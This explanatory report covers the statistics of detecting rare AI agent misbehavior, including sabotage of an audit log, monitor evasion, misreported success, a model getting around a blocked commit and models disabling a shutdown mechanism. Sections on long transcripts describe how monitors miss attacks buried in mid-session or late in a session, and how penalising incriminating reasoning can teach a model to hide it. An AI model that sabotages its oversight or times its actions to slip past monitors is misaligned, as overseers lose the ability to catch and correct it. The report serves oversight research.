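# How many transcripts it takes to detect rare misbehavior by AI models

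## What is being tested, and the statistics needed to follow it

AI agents are models that can act through software tools. They write code and run experiments with little supervision, and the people responsible for them judge them largely by their transcripts. A transcript records the prompts, the agent's outputs, the commands it issued and sometimes its written reasoning from one run. Human or AI reviewers read transcripts for signs that a model is sabotaging its work, hiding its abilities or secretly coordinating with other models. Such behavior may be rare and can look like ordinary error, so reviewers need to know how much evidence one transcript provides and how many they need to support a conclusion.

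Suppose an agent is asked to fix the code that copies its own commands into an audit log. Its twenty-line change passes the tests, but one comparison reads "less than" where it should read "less than or equal to", so the last command of every batch never reaches the log. The reviewer must decide whether this was a mistake or sabotage. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, start from nearly the same case, a coding agent caught putting a bug in the code that monitors it, and warn that what looks like clear evidence of sabotage may be confusion. The distinction matters because a simple filter that holds risky actions for approval will stop a confused agent, while an agent bent on subversion will look for a way around it.

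### Three questions with three sample sizes

Whether the model misbehaved in this transcript is a question about a single episode, meaning one run of a model on one task. The only direct evidence is the twenty lines and the record around them. Reading a thousand other transcripts may change what the reviewer expects of this model, but it adds no direct evidence about this run. Often the reviewer can give only a probability that the model misbehaved.

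Reading more transcripts helps a reviewer determine whether a model misbehaves at some rate. If a model sabotages one episode in 50, a reviewer who draws 100 transcripts at random has an 87% chance of drawing at least one that contains sabotage. If it sabotages one episode in 1,000, the chance is below 10%. The reviewer doesn't need to be sure which transcripts contain sabotage, because it is enough to find more suspicious transcripts than a model that doesn't sabotage would produce.

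Estimating how often a behavior occurs usually takes the most transcripts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real coding sessions and puts severe monitor evasion and severe misrepresentation of success at around 2% of sessions each. With that many independent sessions, the sampling error on a 2% rate is about 0.3 percentage points either way. Two cases in 100 sessions would also give a rate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.2% to 7%. Those two cases would show that the behavior exists, but the interval is far too wide to distinguish a 1% rate from a 5% rate. Halving the width of such an interval takes roughly four times as many sessions.

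### Hypotheses and errors

A statistical test weighs two explanations of the same data. The null hypothesis is the innocent explanation, which stands unless the data count heavily against it, and the alternative hypothesis is the guilty one. The null is easy to get wrong for AI agents. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute of research on AI scheming, argues that "perfect behaviour is not an adequate null hypothesis" because randomness in inputs and outputs produces flaws without ill intent. One of its examples is a study of models cheating at chess, whose definition of a hack included merely unexpected moves, which a bad player also makes. The paper compares the field with the ape-language research of the 1970s, when the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" at the sight of a swan and nobody had worked out how often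 such pairs would turn up by chance.

Even an honest coding agent should therefore be expected to fail fairly often. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 repositories, looking for breakdowns that made developers push back. They sorted these into seven recurring forms, including misreading the project, misreading the developer's intent, breaking rules and writing faulty code. So the null hypothesis for the audit-log case is that the agent produces the same kinds of bugs, at the same rate, as an honest agent of equal skill. The alternative hypothesis is that the agent also shows the unwanted behavior in some share of its episodes.

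The rest of this report uses five symbols repeatedly. A monitor is any person, model or program that reads a transcript and gives it a suspicion score or flags it.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ε | misbehavior rate | share of episodes in which the model does the unwanted thing |
| f | false alarm rate | share of innocent transcripts that the monitor flags |
| t | recall | share of guilty transcripts that the monitor flags |
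| n | sample size | number of episodes whose transcripts enter the test |
| α | significance level | accepted chance of accusing a model that does not misbehave |

The power of a test is the chance that it detects misbehavior when there is some. Once the tester has chosen α, often 5%, power depends on ε, n and how good the monitor is.

The false alarm rate, f, is easy to confuse with the significance level, α, but f applies to a single transcript and α applies to the verdict on the model. A monitor with f = 5% will flag about five of every 100 innocent transcripts. If a reviewer checked 100 transcripts and accused the model after any flag, they would accuse an innocent model more than 99% of the time.

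In practice, f and t can be far from ideal. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human researcher run AI safety experiments, some honestly and some with deliberate sabotage. They then gave 25 auditors, who had AI assistance, up to 90 minutes to review each record. A record counted as flagged if the auditor put the probability of sabotage at or above a threshold. With a threshold of 54%, recall was 51% and the false alarm rate was 31%. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised recall to 82% and the false alarm rate to 73%.

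The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a flag indicates misbehavior. It is the probability of an observation if the model misbehaves divided by its probability if the model does not. For a flag on a single transcript, this is t/f. At the stricter threshold, the auditors' flags had a likelihood ratio of 0.51/0.31, or about 1.6. At the looser threshold, the auditors caught more sabotage, but the ratio was only 1.1, barely above 1, the value at which a flag provides no evidence.

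Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about attempts to provoke harmful behavior. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure is strong evidence that the model is safe, because failure is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If the procedure succeeds against 90% of both, the result provides no evidence either way. A high recall is just as uninformative without the false alarm rate.

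### From evidence to odds

A likelihood ratio becomes a judgment only together with what the reviewer believed beforehand. Bayes' rule in its odds form joins the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. Suppose the reviewer starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a given change from this agent is sabotage. The bug is exactly where it hides the agent's own commands, and the reviewer judges such a bug 20 times likelier from a saboteur than from an honest agent. Multiplying the prior odds by 20 gives 20 to 1,000, or 1 to 50, which is a probability of about 2%. An honest mistake is still far more likely. The result depends heavily on the prior, which for live traffic is the base rate of guilty episodes, and that rate is rarely known.

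Code-breakers worked this way in the Second World War. Alan Turing's wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), typeset and released decades later, called Bayes' rule the factor principle. It gave the example of a man who may have died of heart failure, with prior odds of 1 to 4. The man died in bed (a factor of 8/3), his father died of heart failure (12/5) and his bedroom was on the ground floor (10). Multiplying the prior odds by all three factors, which together come to 64, gives odds of 16 to 1 in favor of heart failure.

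Cryptographic problems can involve thousands of factors, so Turing took logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. His unit was the deciban, and adding ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten. On this scale the audit-log case starts at −30, gains 13 from the bug and ends at −17.

Decibans also add across episodes if the hypothesis is about the agent rather than a single change. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000 that the agent is a saboteur that strikes every time, three episodes, each with a bug of the same evidential weight, add 39 decibans and bring the odds to 8 to 1 in favor. A bug is much weaker evidence for a saboteur that strikes only in a share ε of episodes, because most of its transcripts contain no sabotage. The likelihood ratio for one such bug is then 1 + 19ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 2%, instead of 20.

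Log likelihood ratios add because the probability of several independent results is the product of their probabilities. The results must be independent under each hypothesis. Whether the reviewer assumes the agent is honest or assumes it is a saboteur, a bug in one episode must not make a bug in the next more likely. If all three bugs came from one misleading comment in the codebase, they amount to little more than a single observation, and adding 13 three times would badly overstate the evidence.

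When both hypotheses are fully specified, an optimal test is to add up the log likelihood ratios of the samples and compare the total with a threshold. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) starts from this lemma to work out how many samples a test needs.

### How far apart two hypotheses are

The number of transcripts a test needs depends on how much models that misbehave differ in behavior from models that don't. We can represent each kind of model as a biased coin, where heads means a flagged transcript. The coin for a model that doesn't misbehave lands heads 1% of the time, and the coin for one that does lands heads 2% of the time.

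Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all outcomes, which for the coins is ½ (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01. A test's power can never exceed α by more than this distance, so one toss of these coins can raise power at most one percentage point above α. For a monitor's flag on a single transcript, the distance is t − f, which was 0.20 for the auditors at their stricter threshold.

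KL divergence is the average log likelihood ratio per observation. It is named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced it for discriminating between statistical populations, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*. Suppose the coin being tossed is the guilty one. Heads has a likelihood ratio of 2, with a natural logarithm of 0.693, and turns up 2% of the time. Tails has a ratio of 0.98/0.99, with a logarithm of about −0.0102, and turns up 98% of the time. The weighted average is 0.0039 per toss. A likelihood ratio of 20 has a logarithm of 3.0, so reaching it takes about 770 tosses on average. Going from prior odds of 1 to 1,000 to even odds takes about 1,770.

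If the two coins instead land heads 50% and 51% of the time, the total variation distance is still 0.01, but the KL divergence drops to 0.0002, and reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 takes about 15,000 tosses. Similarly, one extra flag per hundred transcripts is much easier to detect when the monitor almost never flags innocent work than when it flags half of all transcripts, which is much of the practical value of a low false alarm rate.

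The KL divergence for 100 independent tosses is also exactly 100 times the divergence for one. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that total variation distance "does not tensorise", meaning that the value for one toss does not determine the value for many. For 100 tosses of the 1% and 2% coins, the total variation distance is 0.33. *Testing Unate Distributions* (2026) gives the standard inequality that total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For 100 tosses, this bound is 0.44, which is higher than the true value but needs no further computation. A test at α = 5% on 100 tosses therefore cannot have a power above 49%.

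### Why intent is harder to judge than conduct

This arithmetic works only if the two hypotheses predict different transcripts. Hypotheses about conduct usually do. For example, anyone can check whether the last command of each batch reached the log. Sabotage, though, is a claim about why the agent wrote the faulty line. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such incidents, notes that "behavior underdetermines motivation". It classifies a bad action as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realizing it.

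It describes a pair of test cases that show this. In both, an agent has to pay back a friend, and the money goes to an address that is wrong by one letter. In one version, the agent had a hidden instruction to divert the payment. In the other, it did the job honestly, and the experimenters then replaced the right address with the wrong one throughout its record. Because the payment looks the same in both versions, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds don't change however many such payments a reviewer reads. For some hidden behaviors, there are proofs that no test on outputs can detect them.

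Alarming behavior can also have causes other than malice or clumsiness. Turing warned that a calculation comparing two theories leaves out all those "not yet suggested". The essay collects ten alarming incidents that turned out to have more ordinary explanations. In one, models working through math problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped doing this once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. Shenoy and colleagues likewise caution that honest research also contains errors, so finding a flaw does not establish sabotage.

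Researchers also disagree about whether "intent" is the right word. Summerfield and colleagues object to describing models as pretending or scheming when simpler accounts fit the data. A workable answer is to treat a motive as a prediction about how behavior will change with circumstances. The essay reports such an investigation of the model Kimi K2 Thinking, which in 13% of runs got around a blocked commit instead of fixing the errors that blocked it. The rate fell smoothly as the investigators reduced the number of errors, which points to avoidance of effort. When the model could choose the scope of a review, it did not choose the narrow scope more often after cheating, so there was no sign of a cover-up. The investigators concluded that the model was in fact avoiding effort and found no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they allowed that it might have recognized the test.

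The reviewer of the twenty-line change can do something similar by giving the agent many comparable repairs. In some, dropping the last record would hide the agent's own commands, and in others it would hide nothing of interest. An honest agent should make the error about equally often in both groups. If the errors cluster where they conceal something, each additional episode strengthens the evidence that they are deliberate, even if no single transcript looks worse than the original.

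## Choosing what the monitor reads: length, reasoning and internal signals

The reviewer of the audit-log change read twenty lines of code and the record around them. An overseer can often give a reviewer more, such as the full session, the agent's written reasoning, or measurements of the model's internal state as it wrote the faulty line. How much this helps depends on where the evidence of misbehavior is.

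Some signals are spread through the whole text. Suppose a model that hides its abilities chooses slightly different words than an honest model would, so that each token (a word or part of a word) adds 0.01 on average to the log likelihood ratio. After 100 tokens the total is about 1, which multiplies the odds that the model is hiding its abilities by 2.7. After 1,000 tokens the total is about 10, which multiplies those odds by 22,000.

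Other signals appear in only one place in the transcript. The audit-log bug is a single wrong comparison, and once the reviewer has read it, the rest of the session adds evidence only if it bears on how the bug got there. More text can even make a local signal harder to use. Suppose one honest line in 2,000 looks like sabotage, and sabotaged code always has at least one line that does. Only 1% of honest twenty-line changes contain a suspicious line, so finding one in a change that short has a likelihood ratio of about 100. In a 2,000-line change the ratio is 1.6, because 63% of honest changes that long contain one.

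### Watermarks: a known signal in every token

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider builds into a model's text so that anyone with a secret key can recognize it. It is the simplest case of a spread-out signal, because the tester knows exactly what to look for.

The Gumbel-max watermark, a widely studied scheme, uses the key and the preceding text to assign each token in the vocabulary a random-looking number U between 0 and 1. The model gives each token a probability P, and the scheme picks the token with the highest value of log(U)/P. Each token still appears with its original probability, so the text reads normally. The detector uses the key to look up U for each token that appeared. U is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in ordinary text but tends to be closer to 1 in watermarked text.

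*Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) proves that the evidence per token cannot exceed the entropy of the model's choice, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. If a token has probability P, a share P of the possible random numbers would lead the scheme to pick it. Watermarked text always matches its random numbers, while other text matches with probability P, so the likelihood ratio for a match is 1/P. The average of log(1/P) over the tokens the model might pick is the entropy. An even choice between two tokens provides 0.69 per token, and a choice at 99% to 1% provides 0.056. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 50 therefore takes about 6 tokens of the first kind or 70 of the second.

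Several detectors from 2026 update the evidence after each token and stop once it is strong enough. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (Luo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) turns each U into a score Z = −log(1 − U) and multiplies a running total by (1 − λ)e^(λZ), where λ sets how strongly the detector reacts to high scores. With λ = 0.5, a U of 0.95 multiplies the total by 2.2 and a U of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. The total is an e-value, a measure of evidence that stays valid however often the tester checks it. The detector reports a watermark when the total reaches 1/α, which is 20 at α = 5%.

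A sequential detector can need only a short paragraph of text. Huang's dissertation, *Large Language Models as Statistical Decision-Makers at Inference Time* (2026), tested one on text from Llama 2, an open chat model, at α = 2%. It needed a median of 72 tokens, compared with 84.5 for an earlier scheme called SEAL. Two other schemes needed 145 and 734, and two more failed on over half of the texts. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Anytime-Valid Statistical Watermarking*, report needing 13–15% fewer tokens than the best earlier methods. That difference is smaller than the variation between experiments. In another experiment in Huang's dissertation, with the same model, benchmark and sampling temperature, SEAL needed only about 45 tokens.

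The expected number of tokens needed grows with log(1/α), so tightening the false-positive rate α from 2% to 0.01% multiplies it by only about 2.4. Predictable text increases the requirement much more. For detectors that add up token scores, *TTMark* (2026) reports that signal strength, in standard deviations, is proportional to h√T, where h is the entropy per token and T is the number of tokens. Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the text required. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, showed that a better test needs a number of tokens proportional to (1/h) log(1/h). If entropy falls from 0.1 to 0.01, this test needs 20 times as many tokens, while detectors that add up token scores need 100 times as many.

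Very short outputs may leave no room for a signal. *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the lowest possible rate of missed detections for a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. This rate is the sum of the amounts by which each possible output's probability exceeds α, the allowed false-alarm rate. For a one-word answer that is "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, with α = 5%, the sum is 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.90, so even a perfect scheme would miss 90% of watermarked answers.

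Extra tokens can also make detection worse if the detector weights them badly. When Su and colleagues generated text at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more predictable, detectors that simply add up scores missed slightly more watermarks as the text grew. Tokens that the model was nearly certain to choose carry no evidence of a watermark, but their scores still add noise to the sum.

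An overseer looking for sabotage has no equivalent of a watermark key, so they have to guess what a sabotaging model's text would look like. A poor guess weakens detection even for watermarks. Huang's method relies on a reference model that approximates the watermarked one. When Luo and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family as the reference, the detector still missed many watermarked texts, even when the texts were longer.

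### A ceiling on every detector

The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots a monitor's recall against its false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen transcript with misbehavior scores higher than a randomly chosen one without, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

Debate over machine-written text in 2023 produced a simple ceiling on this number. Recall is at most f + TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, and never above 1. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) adds up the area under that line:

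AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.1 the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than guessing. For TV = 0.5 it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. Even then, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% could catch at most 51% of the transcripts that contain misbehavior.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text from the same source, such as the posts of a social media account. The ceiling applies to all the texts a detector judges together, and the distance between collections of texts grows with their size. If a weak monitor flags 55% of guilty texts and 45% of innocent ones, TV is 0.1 for one text and about 0.68 for 100 independent texts, which raises the ceiling on AUROC from 0.595 to 0.95.

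Chakraborty and colleagues say the number of texts needed is proportional to 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples the number. This fits the weak monitor above, but some signals require fewer texts. If 10% of guilty texts contain something that innocent ones never do, TV is again 0.1, but 22 texts give a 90% chance of finding it, with no false alarms.

In one of the paper's experiments, giving a simple word-count classifier two texts instead of one raised AUROC from 73% to 97%. If the scores were normally distributed, averaging two independent ones would give only about 81%, so the gain probably came partly from retraining the classifier on pairs. The paper also shows that dependent samples provide less evidence than independent ones. This matters within a transcript, where passages often repeat the same information.

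### Monitors that lose the thread

These calculations assume that the monitor makes full use of what it reads. Coding-agent transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, and language models are worse at spotting dangerous actions in transcripts that long. In 2026, researchers tested GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since superseded, as monitors. They adjusted the instructions until each model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

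One test used transcripts in which an agent maliciously disabled a firewall. When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity were added before the transcripts, the monitors missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often as without it. With 500,000 tokens added before and 100,000 after, recall fell to 5% for a monitor that did not reason before answering. Recall fell much less for Opus 4.6 when it could use extended reasoning.

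In another test, the researchers added a blatant attack to a single command in an otherwise clean session. The command either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. All three monitors missed some of these attacks in long transcripts, most often when the attack was near the middle. An agent could therefore improve its chances of avoiding detection just by waiting until late in a long session.

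Reminders after each tool call to look for malicious actions helped the monitor catch the blatant attacks, but not the subtler firewall attacks with 300,000 tokens of padding on each side. Running the monitor at several points in the session also raised recall, because some checks came soon after the attack.

Splitting a transcript into shorter pieces also gives the monitor more chances to flag innocent behavior. If a monitor falsely flags 1% of pieces, an innocent session of 800,000 tokens read in 16 separate pieces has about a 15% chance of at least one flag, assuming the errors are independent. The overseer then has to raise the threshold for each piece, which loses some of the recall that splitting restored.

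### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that can read it may learn why the agent did something. In the audit-log case, the bug alone moved the reviewer's estimate from −30 decibans to −17. Suppose the reasoning before the edit contains a plan to keep the last command out of the log. Suppose also that an agent sabotaging the log is 1,000 times more likely to write such a plan than one making an honest mistake. That adds 30 decibans, for a total of +13, or odds of 20 to 1 that the bug was deliberate.

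OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) found that monitors with access to reasoning were more effective than monitors given only actions, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Most of the frontier models it compared were fairly but not perfectly monitorable.

Innocent-looking reasoning is harder to interpret. If honest agents never write down a plan to sabotage and saboteurs do so 90% of the time, the absence of a plan has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which subtracts 10 decibans from the evidence for sabotage. If saboteurs write one down only 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.8 and the absence subtracts about 1 deciban. An overseer who assumes 90% when the true rate is 20% will clear saboteurs far too readily. Training can also lower the rate, because a developer who penalizes incriminating reasoning may teach a model to leave it out and misbehave anyway.

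Reasoning can also contain a plausible excuse for a suspicious action, and a monitor may accept it. One safeguard is to score the actions separately and let the reasoning raise suspicion but never lower it. If each score has a false alarm rate of 1%, flagging a transcript when either score is high gives a combined rate of at most 2%.

### Reading internal activations

An activation probe is a small classifier that checks for misbehavior using the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. The probe is often just a weighted sum of those numbers, and developers train it on labeled examples. It takes very little compute to run and may pick up information that the model never writes down, but it requires access to the model's internals.

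Innocent examples are plentiful, whereas an overseer may have only a handful of guilty ones. A simple model shows what that does to a probe. Suppose each token produces d numbers that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and misbehavior shifts their average by a total distance Δ in some direction. The developer estimates this direction by averaging k guilty examples and subtracting the average of many innocent ones. Random error in the guilty average tilts the estimate, and the separation that remains, in standard deviations, is about

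Δ² / √(Δ² + d/k)

With Δ = 5 and d = 4,000, a perfect probe would have an AUROC above 0.999. A probe trained on ten guilty examples reaches about 0.80, and one trained on 100 reaches about 0.99. If the activations vary in only 100 directions, ten examples are enough for an AUROC above 0.99. A few guilty examples can therefore be enough to train a good probe, but only if the signal is strong and innocent activations vary in few directions.

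The calculation also assumes that the training examples resemble the misbehavior the probe will be used to detect. Developers often have to get examples of misbehavior from model organisms, which are models they train or instruct to misbehave. A probe trained on these examples may learn to recognize the instruction to misbehave, and miss a model that misbehaves without one.

Length matters for probes as well. Suppose a probe's score rises by one standard deviation for 20 tokens in a transcript of 10,000, and the noise is independent between tokens. The average score over the whole transcript then rises by only 0.2 of its standard deviation, which is nearly undetectable. The average over just those 20 tokens rises by about 4.5 of its standard deviations. Among 500 benign 20-token stretches, the highest average would typically be around 3 standard deviations above the mean, so a probe that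 looks for the highest stretch has a good chance of detecting the signal.

### More transcripts or richer ones

Richer transcripts can replace a large number of additional ones when an overseer wants to know whether a model misbehaves at some rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of episodes, and a monitor that sees only its actions catches 20% of those episodes and falsely flags 1% of the rest. The monitor would flag 1.38% of this model's transcripts, compared with 1% for a model that never misbehaves. Telling the two models apart with 80% power at a 5% significance level takes about 5,000 episodes.

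If access to reasoning or a probe raises recall to 60% at the same false alarm rate, the monitor flags 2.18% of transcripts and the test needs about 700 episodes. Adding the reasoning or probe is then the better choice unless it makes each transcript cost more than about seven times as much to collect and review. The comparison holds only if both monitors are measured on the same kind of misbehavior, because 60% recall on model organisms may not carry over to a model that hides its reasoning.

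Reading more transcripts from other runs can't replace a fuller record of this one when the question is whether the agent sabotaged the audit log in this episode, because only that record can show how the wrong comparison got there.

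## How many clean transcripts it takes to bound a rare behavior

Suppose the overseer of the audit-log agent reads 300 of its transcripts and finds no sabotage. The agent may never sabotage its work, or it may do so so rarely that none of the 300 transcripts shows it. Clean transcripts can't prove that the rate is zero, but each one lowers the highest sabotage rate consistent with the transcripts read so far.

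### The rule of three

If an agent misbehaves in a share ε of its episodes, each episode is clean with probability 1 − ε, and n independent episodes are all clean with probability (1 − ε)^n. To rule out a given ε at 95% confidence, the overseer needs enough episodes that a clean record would be only 5% likely at that rate:

(1 − ε)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε). The numerator is about −3 and, for small ε, the denominator is about −ε, so n is about 3/ε. Conversely, n clean episodes put an upper limit of about 3/n on the misbehavior rate, so the 300 clean transcripts limit it to about 1%. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalized in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended it for samples above 30 to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

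The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. At 99% it becomes 4.6, which requires about 50% more transcripts. Ruling out a rate ten times lower requires ten times as many transcripts.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer catches every case. If a monitor has recall t, it flags an episode with probability tε instead of ε, and the upper limit rises to about 3/(nt). The table gives the number of clean transcripts needed at 95% confidence for a monitor with no false positives.

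| Rate to rule out | Recall 100% | Recall 50% | Recall 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 | 1,497 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 59,914 | 149,786 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 5,991,464 | 14,978,660 |

The overseer also has to estimate recall, usually from model organisms. A monitor that catches 20 out of 20 planted attempts has a recall of at least 86% at 95% confidence, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. But if the monitor can't detect the kind of misbehavior the agent actually engages in, no number of clean transcripts can bound the rate of that misbehavior.

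A test with one failure in n episodes still gives an upper limit on the failure rate, of about 4.7/n. An overseer who decides in advance to tolerate one failure therefore needs 473 episodes to rule out a rate of 1 in 100, instead of the 299 needed when no failures are allowed. Discarding the failure and starting a new run of 299 is not valid, because it gives a bad model repeated chances to pass.

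The upper limit is also a poor guess at the rate itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the limit to be conservative can backfire in later decisions. For example, a new model with 300 clean episodes has an upper limit of 1%. An overseer who treats that limit as the model's failure rate would prefer an older model known to fail in 0.5% of episodes, even though the new one has never failed. The paper recommends stating what one believed before the test and using the full range of rates that remain plausible.

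### What counts as one episode

The formula is valid only for independent episodes, but test sets often contain many variations on a few templates. If prompts come in families of m, and results within a family have correlation ρ, the standard correction Kaur gives is to divide n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, so the upper limit is roughly 3.4% instead of 1%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modeling the dependence directly when it is large.

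The choice of unit can also change what a result means. Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2 described a test with 328 harmful prompts, four of which produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can go wrong. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report did not give the number of harmful responses. As Kaur points out, this means readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

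The limit applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. If a model misbehaves only on a kind of request that makes up a tenth of real use but never appears in the test, the test will be clean at any size. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, the test prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. A clean result on these prompts alone is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use. The prompts may still resemble real attacks, since the real queries came from ordinary use.

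### Comparing two models takes many more

Developers often want to show that a new model misbehaves less than the old one. This is much harder than putting a limit on one model's rate. If the old rate is p₁ and the new one is p₂, the number of episodes needed for each model is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.645 sets a one-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% then takes 3,679 episodes per model. The old model would fail about 37 times and the new one about 18 times. The gap between those counts typically varies by about 7 by chance, so a smaller test would often miss the improvement. A two-sided test, which also allows for the new model being worse, needs 4,670 episodes per model.

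Ruling out a small misbehavior rate p for one model takes 3/p clean episodes. Detecting that one model's rate is half of another's takes about 37/p episodes per model, where p is the higher rate. If p is 1 in 10,000, the comparison takes about 371,000 episodes for each model.

Good models often fail the zero-failure test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 episodes without a failure, although its rate is half the 1% the test is meant to rule out. To pass 95% of the time, a model needs a failure rate of at most about 1 in 5,800. A larger test that tolerates a few failures is fairer to models that are safe but not perfect.

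Kaur used both standards to audit eight widely used evaluation suites. None reached 80% power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Power was 14.9% for XSTest with 250 prompts, 22.6% for AdvBench with 520 and 59.3% for SafetyBench with 2,100. Seven of the eight were still large enough for a clean run to rule out a rate of 1%. But a model that misbehaves on 1 in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of a clean run on AdvBench.

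The audit tests only whether the suites are big enough. Kaur assumed the harm rates instead of measuring them, and not all of the suites measure harm. XSTest's 250 prompts, for example, are safe questions that test whether a model refuses too much.

### The evidential ceiling

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. For a clean record, the calculation compares a model with harm rate p to one with half that rate. The likelihood ratio is

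[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

With 520 prompts and p = 1 in 1,000, this is 0.77. If the overseer started with even odds that the model had the higher rate, a perfect score would lower the probability only from 50% to 44%. Reducing the odds tenfold would take 4,602 clean prompts at p = 1 in 1,000 and 46,049 at p = 1 in 10,000.

The size of the largest feasible test limits how rare a behavior a clean record can help rule out. Suppose that test has 100,000 prompts, and we are comparing a model that misbehaves at a given rate with one that misbehaves half as often. A clean record can halve the odds of the higher rate only if that rate is at least about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer behavior, Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. If the comparison is instead with a model that never misbehaves, the same clean record can halve the odds for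 rates down to about 0.7 in 100,000.

In the same comparison, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean record when p is below about 0.7/n, which is 1 in 750 for a test of 520 prompts. When p is 1 in 10,000, a clean record in that test divides the odds of the higher rate by only 1.03, while a single failure multiplies them by 1.95.

At a rate of 1 in 100, the clean record is the more informative result and divides the odds by about 14. One failure in 520 also counts in the model's favor, dividing the odds by about 7, because the worse model would average about five failures and the better one between two and three.

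In this comparison, a failure can at most double the odds, because both models sometimes fail. When the question is whether a model is capable of the behavior at all, one failure that testers can reproduce is nearly conclusive, but a clean record provides almost no evidence about very rare behavior.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

If a behavior has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each query, a model that answers a billion queries a day will show it about a thousand times a day. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate takes three million clean transcripts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from far smaller tests, using information that a count of failures leaves out.

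Their starting point is the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that a random response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query with a probability of 1 in 100 and one with a probability of 1 in a billion will usually both produce a harmless response. The first is much more worrying, and a large deployment will include queries that are riskier still. The forecast has four steps:

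1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set of, for example, 1,000 queries.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the top 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest query in a deployment of 100,000.

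For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halved when the number of queries grew tenfold. If this pattern holds, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest of 100,000 will have about 10⁻¹. A behavior that almost never appeared in testing would appear in about one in ten responses to that last query.

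The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard shapes. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that becomes a straight line on this scale. The theory doesn't guarantee that model behavior has this shape, so the forecast had to be tested.

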